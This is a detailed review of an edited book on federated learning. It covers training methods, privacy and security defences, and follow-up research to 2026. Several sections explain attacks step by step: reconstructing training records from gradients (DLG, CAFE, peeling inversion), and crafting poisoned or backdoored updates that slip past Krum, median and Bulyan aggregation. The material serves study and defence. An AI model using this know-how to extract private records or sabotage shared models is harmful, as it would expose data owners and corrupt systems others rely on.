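# "Federated Learning: A Comprehensive Overview of Methods and Applications", edited by Heiko Ludwig and Nathalie Baracaldo

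## What the book covers and who wrote it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several owners, who never hand it over. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting model updates to a central server. The server merges these updates into one shared model and sends it back for more training. Hospitals, for example, can build a diagnostic model together without exchanging patient files. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google popularised the idea with a 2017 paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and a large research literature followed within a few years.

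*Federated Learning: A Comprehensive Overview of Methods and Applications* (2022), edited by Heiko Ludwig and Nathalie Baracaldo, has 25 chapters. Both editors worked at IBM Research in San Jose, California, as did many of the contributors. The editors begin their case for federated learning by explaining why data often cannot move. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR restrict what a company may do with personal records, and some countries do not let certain data leave. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and sometimes there is too much data to transfer.

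### One round of training

In the opening chapter Ludwig and Baracaldo describe all federated methods with one scheme. The participants that hold data are the parties, and the server that coordinates them is the aggregator. At the start of a round the aggregator takes the current model and turns it into a query. For a neural network the query usually contains the current weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Each party then runs local training: it starts from those weights, trains on its own dataset and arrives at a model update, which it sends back as its reply. When the expected replies are in, the aggregator merges them (the book's word is "fusion") and has the model for the next round. In symbols, with $M_t$ for the model after round $t$ and $D_k$ for the dataset that only party $k$ can read:

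$$q_t = Q(M_{t-1}), \qquad r_{k,t} = L(q_t, D_k), \qquad M_t = F(r_{1,t}, \ldots, r_{n,t})$$

$Q$ generates the query, $L$ is the local training step and $F$ is the merging step. The cycle repeats until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds. A simple statistical model like Naive Bayes may need only one merge, while neural networks typically need many rounds.

The best-known choice for $F$ is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from the 2017 paper. It averages the parties' weights, and parties with more training samples count for more:

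$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t,k}$$

Here $w_{t,k}$ is the set of weights that party $k$ sends in round $t$, $n_k$ is its number of samples, and $n$ is the total number of samples across all parties. Suppose three parties hold 100, 300 and 600 samples, and after local training one weight is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The aggregator computes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. It does the same for every other weight and sends the results to the parties to start the next round.

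A plain average of the three values would have been about 0.37, so weighting by sample count has moved the result somewhat towards the largest party's value. The aggregator needs the sample counts to do this weighting, and in some federations even those are confidential. *IBM Federated Learning* (Ludwig, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2020), a white paper on the software that the editors' team built, describes an unweighted average that works without them.

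FedAvg reduces communication by having each party go through its data several times before it replies. In federated SGD, a simpler method, a party computes one gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) and sends it immediately. The drawback of FedAvg is that the local models drift apart between messages, and they drift further when the parties' data differ. Researchers call data whose distribution varies from party to party "non-IID", and much of the book is about how to handle it.

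The scheme also works for models that have no weights to average. To grow a decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of questions, the aggregator proposes questions and each party replies with counts of how its records would divide. The aggregator adds up the counts, picks the question that separates the classes best, and moves on to the next branch. Ludwig and colleagues point out that the aggregator does the heavy computing for a tree, whereas the parties do it for a neural network.

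### A few organisations or millions of phones

The term "federated learning" covers two quite different situations. In the first, a few organisations train a model together, or one multinational trains a model across its own data centres, perhaps with fewer than ten parties. The literature calls this "cross-silo", and Ludwig and Baracaldo also call it the enterprise case. In the second, called "cross-device", the parties are phones or sensors, and there may be hundreds of millions of them.

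The two settings therefore need different engineering. With eight banks, the aggregator relies on an update from nearly every bank in every round and can identify each one, and a dropout is a serious problem. With phones, it samples devices each round, sets a time limit and proceeds without those that are switched off. A given phone might take part only once.

The editors write mainly for the first case, as they say at the end of their opening chapter. This helps explain why the book gives space to decision trees, which suit the tables where companies keep much of their data, and to parties that hold different kinds of information about the same customers. The systems chapters are an exception, since their authors mostly have phones and sensors in mind.

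### The chapters

The seven chapters after the introduction cover federated learning as a machine-learning problem. Ong, Baracaldo and Zhou (2022), in *Tree-Based Models for Federated Learning Systems*, cover decision trees and XGBoost, a popular method that builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Witherspoon, Steuer and Desai (2022), in *Semantic Vectorization*, discuss models that represent texts and graphs as lists of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. They also discuss sites that cannot train together. Each of these sites keeps its own model, and translating between the models' lists of numbers lets a search run across all the sites.

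Two chapters cover personalisation, because a single shared model may not suit any individual party well. In *Personalization in Federated Learning*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2022) give the example of a phone keyboard completing the sentence "I live in the state of", where a single global model would suggest the same state to everyone. They also divided a standard set of handwritten digits unevenly among 100 parties and compared the shared FedAvg model with models that each party had trained alone. When the data were very uneven, the shared model did worse than the local one for a significant number of parties. One further pass of training on each party's own data made up much of the shortfall.

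Their explanation for why such a crude fix works is one of the nicer pieces of theory in the book. If each party takes $K$ local steps, the FedAvg update splits into two pieces:

$$\nabla_{\text{FedAvg}} = \nabla_{\text{FedSGD}} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \nabla_{\text{FOMAML}}(j)$$

The first piece is the ordinary federated SGD update. The second comes from first-order MAML, a method for finding a starting point from which a model can adapt to a new task in a few steps. FedAvg therefore prepares a model for fine-tuning, although it wasn't designed to. With only one local step ($K = 1$), the second piece vanishes and the model is hard to personalise. More local steps make personalisation easier up to a point, after which the shared model's performance becomes unstable.

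Yu, Kundu and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized, Robust Federated Learning with Fed+*, go further and drop the requirement that the parties agree on one model. Each party minimises its own error plus a penalty for straying from the common average (or median). With a penalty of zero, each party trains alone, and with an infinite penalty, they all share a single model again. The work was motivated by a financial portfolio problem on which FedAvg and several related methods collapsed during training. The collapses coincided with sudden large jumps in the weights, which occurred when the average replaced each local model. A party training alone on the same data did not collapse, so the cause was the averaging and not a faulty or hostile participant.

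Two more chapters deal with communication overhead. Joshi and Wang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization Algorithms*, analyse what happens when parties take $\tau$ local steps between messages. The communication delay per step shrinks by a factor of $\tau$, but the bound on the final error contains a term that grows with $\tau - 1$. They recommend communicating rarely at first and more often later. One rule they present scales $\tau$ with the square root of the remaining loss, so a run that starts with 20 local steps would go down to 10 once the loss has fallen to a quarter of its initial value. The chapter also covers compressing the updates.

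Yurochkin and Sun (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Model Fusion*, ask how well models can be combined in a single round of communication. The order of the units in a neural network layer is arbitrary, so two parties may learn the same features in a different order, and averaging position by position then mixes unrelated features. Yurochkin and Sun therefore match similar units before averaging them. This works in one round for fairly shallow networks, and a party could delete its data once it has trained its local model. Deeper networks have to be matched layer by layer, which takes several rounds and requires the parties to keep their data.

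The last chapter in this group, *Federated Learning and Fairness* (Abay, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), is another that the editors wrote together, this time with two colleagues. It covers discrimination by traits such as sex and race. Federated training adds its own sources of bias. FedAvg gives more influence to parties with more data, so a hospital in a poor district with fewer patients has less influence on the model. If the aggregator takes the fastest phones first, the model leaves out data from owners of cheap phones. Merging rules that discard unusual updates can also discard those from a minority group.

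Most standard remedies need access to all the data, which nobody has in federated learning. Reweighing is one that a party can apply by itself. In a toy table of eight people, four are women and five earn more than $50,000. If sex and income were unrelated, the expected number of high-earning women would be 2.5. The table has two, so each of them gets a weight of 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 in training. The three high-earning men each get 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83.

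Zawad, Yan and Anwar wrote all four chapters of the second part, which covers systems and frameworks. *Introduction to Federated Learning Systems* (2022) describes the hardware and the sequence of messages. *Local Training and Scalability of Federated Learning Systems* (2022) covers the limits of small devices (memory, battery, network) and ways to arrange aggregators, including peer-to-peer designs with no central server and asynchronous designs that merge each update as it arrives.

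*Straggler Management* (2022), the third chapter, is about slow participants. An aggregator that waits for every reply is only as fast as the slowest device it has picked. By the chapter's formula, if a tenth of all devices are slow and the aggregator selects 50 at random, the chance of getting at least one slow device is above 99%. The chapter's solution is TiFL, a system that sorts parties into tiers by response time and draws each round's participants from a single tier. In a test with 182 parties on handwritten characters, TiFL reached 82.1% accuracy against 82.4% for random selection, in about a seventh of the time. Always using the fastest tier lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, because those parties held the least data. The fourth, *Systems Bias in Federated Learning* (2022), adds devices that drop out halfway and looks at error, fairness, cost and training time together.

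Privacy and security fill the third part, with three chapters on leaks of training data and two on hostile participants.

The short fourth part covers two arrangements in which the parties' data or models do not align in the usual way. In *Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues (2022) deal with parties that hold different information about the same people. In an example from the opening chapter, a family doctor has a patient's visit records, a radiologist has the scans, and an orthopaedic surgeon has the surgical records and is the only one who knows the outcome of the operation. None of them can train the full model alone. They first have to match each patient's records, which requires cryptography if they are not to show each other the files. The more familiar arrangement, in which two hospitals hold the same kind of record on different patients, is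 called "horizontal".

The book's terminology varies between chapters. In their systems chapters, Zawad, Yan and Anwar use "horizontal" to mean cross-device and "vertical" to mean cross-silo. The editors define these as separate distinctions, so two hospitals with different patients, for example, are both horizontal and cross-silo.

*Split Learning* (Vepakomma and Raskar, 2022) describes a way to train a neural network that is divided into two parts. In the basic version, one side has the input data and the first layers, and the other has the remaining layers and the correct answers. The first side runs the data through its layers and sends the resulting values to the second, which finishes the computation, measures the error and sends back corrections. Both authors were among the researchers who proposed the technique for health data in 2018.

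The book ends with six chapters on applications, two of them on finance. *Federated Learning for Collaborative Financial Crimes Detection* (Suzumura, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) covers money laundering, which regulators require banks to fight. Banks therefore have good reason to cooperate, but none will show its transactions to a competitor. *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Yu, Wynter and Lim, 2022) describes in detail the investment problem that caused the training collapses in the Fed+ chapter.

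Health care also has two chapters, *Application of Federated Learning in Medical Imaging* by Degan, Abedin and colleagues (2022) and *Advancing Healthcare Solutions with Federated Learning* by Tarcar (2022). The remaining two are *A Privacy-preserving Product Recommender System* by Hoang Trong, Srivatsa and Verma (2022) and *Application of Federated Learning in Telecommunications and Edge Computing* by Mangla (2022).

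### The editors and contributors

The table of contents lists 47 contributors, most of them from IBM Research. In the first thirteen chapters, 17 of the 21 contributors give an IBM address. The other four are Yuekai Sun of the University of Michigan, Gauri Joshi of Carnegie Mellon University, and Syed Zawad and Feng Yan of the University of Nevada, Reno.

Many contributors describe methods that they or their colleagues invented. Zawad, Yan, Anwar and both editors co-wrote the original TiFL paper, Yurochkin developed the matching technique in his fusion chapter, and the creators of Fed+ wrote the chapter on it. They know these methods especially well, but they are not neutral when comparing them with rival methods.

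Baracaldo co-wrote seven chapters (1, 2, 8, 13, 17, 18 and 20), including one on leaks of training data and one on hostile participants. Ludwig co-wrote three (1, 8 and 20), none of them in the security part.

That fits the jobs they held at the time, according to Springer's page for *Federated Learning* (2022). Ludwig, who has a doctorate in information systems from the University of Bamberg, was a senior manager for AI platforms and coordinated IBM Research's federated learning programme. Baracaldo received a PhD from the University of Pittsburgh in 2016 and led the AI security and privacy team. Her team designed IBM's federated learning framework, which became part of the company's Watson Machine Learning product.

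The framework is the practical counterpart of the book. The 2020 white paper has Ludwig as first author and Baracaldo as second, and it describes queries, local training, replies and merging in nearly the same way as chapter 1 does two years later. Ludwig and colleagues describe a Python library for companies whose data scientists already have a working model and do not want to rewrite it. A module on the aggregator's side makes the queries and merges the replies, and a matching module on the party's side does the training. Another layer hides the differences between machine-learning libraries such as Keras, PyTorch and scikit-learn, so the same merging code works with all of them.

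The library came with FedAvg, federated decision trees and XGBoost, several reinforcement-learning algorithms, and protections against leaks and bad updates. Some of its design choices reflect the practical needs of companies. For example, some connection types don't require a party to open a network port, which can take a long time to get approved in a large company.

In their preface, dated September 2021, Ludwig and Baracaldo wrote that the first viable commercial frameworks were just reaching the market. Springer published the e-book on 7 July 2022 and the 534-page hardcover a day later. A paperback followed in July 2023.

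## Choosing a defence against leaks of training data

Someone who sees a party's model updates can sometimes reconstruct the training records from them. In *Protecting Against Data Leakage in Federated Learning*, Baracaldo and Xu (2022) choose a defence by considering, in order, who might attack, what the attacker can see, what it could learn, and which defence fits. They argue that no single defence suits every federation, because each one slows training, reduces accuracy or adds expense.

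### Who might attack and what they could learn

The aggregator is in the best position to extract training data, because in an unprotected federation it sees every party's update in every round, as well as the merged models. A party sees only the merged models, and an outsider can only query the final model. Some attackers only observe, while others interfere with training. For example, an aggregator can send out a doctored model, and a party can send a doctored update. Parties can also collude with each other or with the aggregator. Baracaldo and Xu assume that the connections are secure, so they don't consider eavesdroppers.

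*Federated Learning: A Comprehensive Overview of Methods and Applications* sorts inference attacks by what the attacker wants. Data extraction recovers actual training records, pixel by pixel or word by word. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data, which is harmful if, for example, everyone in that data has the same illness. Model inversion constructs a typical example of a class. When each class is one person's face, the result looks like that person, but when the members of a class have little in common, it may show nothing useful. Property inference uncovers information unrelated to the model's task. For instance, an attacker could tell from a model trained on computer logs whether the machines that produced the logs had certain security holes.

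All four attacks are possible against any finished model, however its owner trained it. Federated training adds versions that exploit the exchange of updates. An aggregator can try to reconstruct records from gradients. A party that wants to know whether anyone holds a certain record can alter its own update so that the shared model does worse on that record. If another party has the record, that party's local training sharply reduces the error again, and the attacker looks for the drop in the next merged model. A curious party can also carry out federated versions of model inversion and property inference.

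### Why gradients reveal data

A party's gradient depends on the training examples used to compute it. For example, in a text classifier with one input for each word in its vocabulary, the weights for a word get a non-zero gradient only if the word occurs in the party's texts. The aggregator can therefore tell from the gradient which words those texts contain.

In a fully connected layer, where every input feeds every unit, the gradients can reveal a record exactly. For a single record $x$, the gradient of a unit's weights is $c \cdot x$ and the gradient of its bias (a constant the unit adds) is $c$, where $c$ measures how strongly the error depends on that unit. If the record is (0.2, 0.7) and $c$ is 0.5, the party sends 0.10 and 0.35 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the record.

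Parties normally average the gradient over a batch of records, which mixes them together. Deep leakage from gradients (DLG), an attack from 2019, deals with small batches by trial and error. The aggregator invents random records and labels, computes the gradient they would produce, and keeps adjusting them until it matches the real one:

$$\min_{\hat{X},\,\hat{y}} \left\| \nabla_\theta L(X, y) - \nabla_\theta L(\hat{X}, \hat{y}) \right\|^2$$

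Here $X$ and $y$ are the real records and labels, $\hat{X}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the invented ones, $L$ is the error, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. *Data Leakage in Federated Learning* (Jin, Chen and Chen, 2022) reports that DLG works only for batches of fewer than eight images, each smaller than 64 × 64 pixels. Larger batches therefore looked like a good defence.

Their chapter presents CAFE, an attack that works on large batches. These are hard to attack because many different sets of records have the same average gradient, just as many sets of three numbers add up to 15. CAFE keeps one invented record for every real one. Each round, the aggregator notes which real records are in the batch and compares their gradient with that of the matching invented records. The batches combine the records differently each time, and each new combination rules out wrong answers. In the same way, someone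 who also knows that pairs of the three numbers add up to 7, 10 and 13 can work out that the numbers are 2, 5 and 8.

The attack also penalises invented images that are noisier than natural ones. The aggregator derives the real images' inputs to the first fully connected layer from the gradients, and the attack makes the invented images produce matching inputs.

Jin, Chen and Chen tested CAFE with four parties and 40 images per round. They scored the recovered images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means a better recovery, and treated 30 as the threshold for a leak. When the parties held different images, CAFE scored 35 to 37 on three standard collections and DLG scored about 10. With 160 images per round, CAFE scored between 31 and 35. When each party held a quarter of every image (the vertical arrangement), CAFE scored 66, 66 and 39. DLG scored 35, 45 and 29, which is hard to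 reconcile with the claim that it fails beyond a handful of images. Without the match with the first fully connected layer, CAFE's vertical score on one collection fell from 66 to below 13.

The attack requires the aggregator to know which records are in each batch. It does in vertical training, because the parties must line up their records. Jin, Chen and Chen concede that the assumption may be too strong in the horizontal case, where hospitals hold different patients. The title of an earlier conference paper on the attack, *CAFE* by Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), mentions only vertical federated learning. Baracaldo and Xu also question this whole family of attacks, because most of them need gradients, whereas parties often send weights after several local steps, and nobody had tested that case properly by 2022.

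### Hiding the updates

Secure aggregation lets the aggregator combine the updates without seeing any single one. The easiest version to follow uses pairwise masks. Suppose three parties have the updates 2, 5 and 8. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 1 for parties one and two, 2 for one and three, and 3 for two and three. The lower-numbered party in each pair adds the secret to its update, and the other subtracts it. Party one sends 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, party two sends 5 − 1 + 3 = 7, and party three sends 8 − 2 − 3 = 3. These add up to 15, the same total as the real updates. In practice, the masks are random numbers large enough to hide the updates completely. If a party drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the parties share backup pieces of the secrets beforehand.

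Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The parties encrypt their updates with a common key, the aggregator adds them without being able to read them, and the parties decrypt the total. Partially homomorphic schemes need less computation but can only add, which is enough for averaging but not for more elaborate merging rules. With a variant called threshold Paillier, several parties must cooperate to decrypt the total, and the aggregator then receives it in readable form.

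In functional encryption, the aggregator gets a key that reveals one particular weighted sum of the parties' updates and nothing else. In HybridAlpha, which Baracaldo and Xu describe, a separate authority issues these keys. An aggregator that asked for the weights (0, 0, 1) would learn party three's update, so the authority refuses any request that covers too few parties. If a party drops out, the aggregator leaves it out of the sum.

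Trusted execution environments protect the place where the parties' model updates are merged. Jayaram and Verma (2022), in *Private Parameter Aggregation for Federated Learning*, describe Truda, a system they helped to build. Its aggregators run in encrypted memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. A checking server confirms that the processor is genuine and the start-up software is unaltered, then gives the aggregator a secret signing key. Before joining, each party sends the aggregator a random number and checks the signature on the reply. Jayaram and Verma report an extra delay of 2 to 4 per cent per round, with no loss of accuracy.

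| Method | What the aggregator sees | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Only encrypted numbers | Heavy computation and communication |
| Threshold Paillier | The merged model | Three messages per round; new keys when a party joins |
| Pairwise masks | The merged model | Four messages per round; new keys when a party joins; overhead that, in the original design, grows with the square of the number of parties |
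| Functional encryption (HybridAlpha) | The merged model | One message per round; an extra authority that everyone must trust |
| Trusted execution environment | The software handles the updates, but its operator cannot read them | Special processors, careful key management and protection against side-channel attacks |

An aggregator that sees the merged model can sometimes work out one party's protected update by comparing rounds. Suppose three parties' updates hardly change between rounds, and party three misses the second round. If the totals are 15 and then 7, party three's update must be about 8. For small federations, Baracaldo and Xu advise including every party in every round or keeping the total encrypted.

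They also say that secure aggregation prevents inference from individual updates. But the horizontal form of CAFE, described in chapter 15, matches the gradient averaged over all the parties. Most of these methods give the aggregator exactly that average, so an aggregator that knew the batches could still run the attack.

### Hiding individual records in the model

The parties still receive the merged model, and outsiders may query it. Secure aggregation does nothing about what they can infer from the model itself. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise during training. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in a single record and any set $S$ of possible results,

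$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance that makes the requirement easier to meet. With $\delta = 0$, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$, and 22,000 when $\varepsilon = 10$.

To meet the definition of differential privacy, the trainer limits how much any one record can change the result and adds noise in proportion to that limit. Baracaldo and Xu write that $\varepsilon$ should ideally be no higher than 0.1, and that the usual recommendation is at most 1. In practice, classical models need values up to 10, and values above 100 are common for neural networks. At 100, the definition allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, so the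 guarantee is worthless, though the noise may still stop a particular attack.

Even a small $\varepsilon$ does not prevent property inference. Suppose 70 per cent of a hospital's training images come from one type of scanner. Removing any one image barely changes that share, so a model can satisfy the definition and still reveal the share. A model is supposed to learn general patterns in the data. The definition protects single records, but a hospital or bank that joins a federation may want to hide facts about its records as a whole.

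The amount of noise depends on who adds it. If the parties trust the aggregator, it can add the noise once, to the merged model ("global" differential privacy). If they don't, each party adds noise to its own update ("local" differential privacy), which often makes the model perform poorly.

Combining local noise with secure aggregation protects records with less total noise than local noise alone. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance needed to protect a record in whatever the aggregator can see. With local noise alone, the aggregator sees every update, so each of the $n$ parties must add noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in the total has variance $n\sigma^2$. With secure aggregation, the aggregator sees only the total, so each party can add noise of variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the noise in the total has variance $\sigma^2$. With ten parties, this reduces the variance to a tenth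 and the standard deviation by a factor of about 3.2.

Baracaldo and Xu state the factor as $n$ and cite *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* by Truex, Steinke and colleagues (2018) for the mathematics, but that paper gives $t - 1$, where $t$ is the minimum number of honest parties that do not collude. Colluding parties know their own noise and can subtract it, so the honest parties' noise has to be enough on its own.

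If only five of ten parties are honest and each party adds noise of variance $\sigma^2/10$, the total is the required $\sigma^2$, but the other five can collude to subtract their own noise and leave only half of it. Truex and colleagues instead have each party add $\sigma^2/4$, which leaves $1.25\sigma^2$ after the colluders subtract theirs. The total is then $2.5\sigma^2$, a quarter of the $10\sigma^2$ that results when each party adds the full $\sigma^2$. With ten honest parties the total falls to a ninth of $10\sigma^2$, and with two it doesn't fall at all. The number of honest parties, $t$, also sets the decryption threshold. Of the $n$ parties, $n - t + 1$ must cooperate to decrypt, which is six here, so the five colluders cannot decrypt anything by themselves.

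Truex and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten parties and measured its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the hybrid scored 0.90 and local noise scored 0.72. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the scores were 0.96 and 0.94. The hybrid therefore helps most when the privacy requirement is strict. For a simpler model, with only half the parties trusted, the hybrid scored 0.85 and local noise scored 0.75.

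### Three federations

A company whose data sits in several clouds or countries has little reason to distrust its own parties or aggregator. Baracaldo and Xu consider plain federated learning over secure connections enough in this case. If outsiders will use the finished model, the aggregator can add global differential privacy.

Competitors, such as banks that want to detect fraud together, might each profit from learning about the others' customers, but they may be able to agree on an aggregator. Contracts and audits help, and a trusted execution environment lets the banks check what code the aggregator runs. Baracaldo and Xu recommend trusting the aggregator where possible, since one that can read individual updates can also screen them for sabotage. It can also add the noise itself. If the banks trust the aggregator with the merged model but not with single updates, and fear that some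 rivals will collude, Baracaldo and Xu recommend the Truex hybrid. They suggest HybridAlpha if the banks worry that the aggregator will single out one bank's update.

When the parties don't trust the aggregator even with the model, the book recommends homomorphic encryption, plus differential privacy if the parties might infer things about each other from the model. In the basic scheme, all the parties hold the same decryption key, so any party that passed it to the aggregator would expose everyone's updates.

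Both of the book's editors co-wrote the Truex hybrid and HybridAlpha, and Xu is HybridAlpha's first author. The message counts are easy to check because they follow from how the protocols work. The claim that partial homomorphic encryption uses more resources than its rivals is weaker, because Baracaldo and Xu's source is their own HybridAlpha paper. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) still combines the same two kinds of protection and cites HybridAlpha.

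### The advice against work from 2025 and 2026

The risk a federation faces from gradient attacks now depends largely on how its parties train. In *SoK*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested leading gradient-matching attacks under more realistic conditions. When an attack reconstructed small photographs after one local training step, their visual difference from the originals scored 0.019. After eight steps the score was 0.25, and Du and colleagues regard anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Parties with thousands of records take far more than eight steps. The attacks also worked only early in training, and they tended to lose private details, such as the time on a clock whose outline was recovered.

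Du and colleagues also found that simple processing of the updates, such as rounding them to save bandwidth, stopped the attacks without reducing accuracy. Baracaldo and Xu had left compression out of their comparison because adaptive attacks had beaten it. Both findings can be true, because a defence without a proof can stop current attacks and fail against later ones. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales values inside a network, is a similar case. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) showed that published attacks were impractical when parties updated the technique's statistics during training, but they also introduced an attack that worked.

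Du and colleagues wrote in *SoK* that an aggregator that only watches could use exact algebra to recover no more than a single image, and only from a shallow network. That is now out of date, because *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) recovered 94 to 100 per cent of photographs in batches of up to 128, together with their labels. The method looks for a unit that only one record in the batch activates and recovers that record by the division shown earlier. It then subtracts the record's contribution from the gradient, which leaves other units with a single record each, and repeats. An aggregator that also tampers with the model can recover more than 90 per cent of a batch of several hundred.

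The attack needs the gradient from a single training step and a network that starts with a fully connected ReLU layer. The tests without tampering used a small network with fresh random weights. Image models rarely start with such a layer, but many models for tabular data do. The method recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records, which should concern the companies the book is written for.

Other researchers are extending the attacks to new settings. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) target realistic federations in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) covers attacks on vision transformers, a type of image model, when only a small set of added weights is trained. Bouros and Liavas (2026) improve reconstructions in some settings by using knowledge about the inputs to each layer, in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*.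 The review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate leaks over several rounds and attacks on language models.

Large batches are no longer a defence by themselves, but taking many local steps before each update still makes reconstruction much harder. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi point out that secure aggregation leaves some attacks open, such as membership inference, so people usually combine it with differential privacy, much as Baracaldo and Xu advised. Their own attack may be another reason to combine the two. If eight parties each take one step on 16 records, the total of their gradients is the gradient of a single batch of 128. In principle, an aggregator could recover individual records from that total too, although it would not learn which party each record came from.

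## Combining updates when some participants are hostile

A party can damage the shared model by sending a bad update, and the aggregator has little to check that update against. Ludwig and Baracaldo explain in their opening chapter that defences for ordinary machine learning often search the training data for signs of tampering, but the aggregator has only the updates. An odd update may come from an attacker or from an honest party with unusual records, such as a children's hospital among general hospitals. An attacker who picks the right moment can do damage in only a few rounds, and new attacks appear that get around each published defence.

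In *Security and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Rawat, Zizzo and colleagues (2022) distinguish outsiders from insiders. An outsider can insert bad records into an honest party's data. An insider is itself a party, so it can put any values in its update, and several insiders can collude. Researchers call a party that may send arbitrary updates "Byzantine", whether the cause is malice or a broken machine.

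The right defence depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers want to wreck the model, which usually means changing it a lot. Others try to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, for example by relabelling every green car in their training data. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a certain pattern of pixels. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor, and a single hostile party can sometimes plant one.

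### Why a plain average fails

If the aggregator takes a plain average of $N$ updates, one party can set the result to any value $w$ by sending

$$v_N = N w - \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} v_k$$

Suppose three honest parties send −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 for one model parameter, and a fourth party wants the average to be −1. It sends 4 × (−1) − 0.5 = −4.5. An attacker who doesn't know the other values can still ruin the model by sending a huge number. Giving the parties different fixed weights in the average doesn't help, because no linear combination of updates can withstand even one Byzantine party, a result that *GuardFed* (2025) credits to Blanchard and colleagues.

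### Rules that compare updates

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the harm a bad update can do. Krum, one of the earliest such rules, picks a single update that lies close to its neighbours. If at most $F$ of the $N$ parties are bad, Krum gives update $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ contains the $N - F - 2$ updates nearest to $v_i$. The lowest score wins. If Krum added up the distances to all the updates, one colluder could send an extreme value that dragged the centre of the group towards its partner's update.

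Krum requires $N > 2F + 2$. The aggregator has to compare every pair of updates, and training is slow because each round uses only one party's update. The Multi-Krum variant speeds up training by averaging several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Even within its limit, Krum can pick a bad update. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, six honest parties send 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, and three attackers all send −0.21. Three attackers among nine parties meets the requirement, and Krum scores each update by the sum of its four smallest squared distances to the others. An attacker's update is at distance zero from the other two attackers' updates, and its next nearest are 0 and 0.1, so its score is 0.0441 + 0.0961 = 0.1402. The lowest-scoring honest update is 0, at 0.01 + 3 × 0.0441 = 0.1423. Krum therefore chooses −0.21, although the honest average is about 0.31. The attackers could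 have gone to about −0.226 before Krum switched to an honest update.

The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately and takes the middle value:

$$w^{(j)} = \operatorname{median}\left(v_1^{(j)}, \ldots, v_N^{(j)}\right)$$

It needs an honest majority, which guarantees that the median lies within the range of the honest values. The chapter states that the median must then come from an honest party, but that is not quite right. If the honest values are 1, 2 and 10 and the hostile ones are 3 and 4, the median is 3, a hostile value.

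That range can be wide enough for attackers to reverse the direction of an update. If two attackers both send −1 alongside the earlier honest values of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is −0.2, so the weight moves down although the honest average is about 0.17.

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the average. In one version, the aggregator drops the $F$ largest and $F$ smallest values of each weight and averages the set $U_j$ that remains:

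$$w^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|U_j|} \sum_{i \in U_j} v_i^{(j)}$$

Bulyan combines Krum with trimming. Krum measures distance over all the weights together, so an attacker can make a large change to a few weights without standing out. Bulyan runs Krum $N - 2F$ times, setting aside the chosen update each time, and then takes a trimmed mean of the chosen updates. It needs $N \ge 4F + 3$ parties to withstand $F$ attackers, so withstanding three attackers takes 15 parties, compared with nine for Krum.

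All these rules work best when honest updates resemble each other. If the honest values of a weight have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, attackers can send $\mu + k\sigma$ with a modest $k$. Some honest parties will then be further from the mean than the attackers are, and even Bulyan is likely to accept the attackers' updates. When the parties' data differ more, $\sigma$ is larger, so attackers can send values further from the mean without being filtered out.

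### Rules that use more information

Zeno avoids comparing parties with each other. The aggregator keeps some data of its own, $X$, and tests how much each update would improve the model on it:

$$s = L(w, X) - L(w - \gamma v, X) - \rho \lVert v \rVert^2$$

$L$ is the error, $\gamma$ is the size of the training step, and the last term penalises large updates. The aggregator averages the updates with the highest scores. Getting suitable data for the aggregator is difficult.

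AFA (adaptive model averaging) gives each party a reputation. In every round the aggregator computes an average, discards updates that are unusually far from it, and repeats this until none stand out. It then merges the set $K$ of remaining updates:

$$\sum_{k \in K} \frac{p_k n_k}{P}\, v_k, \qquad P = \sum_{k \in K} p_k n_k$$

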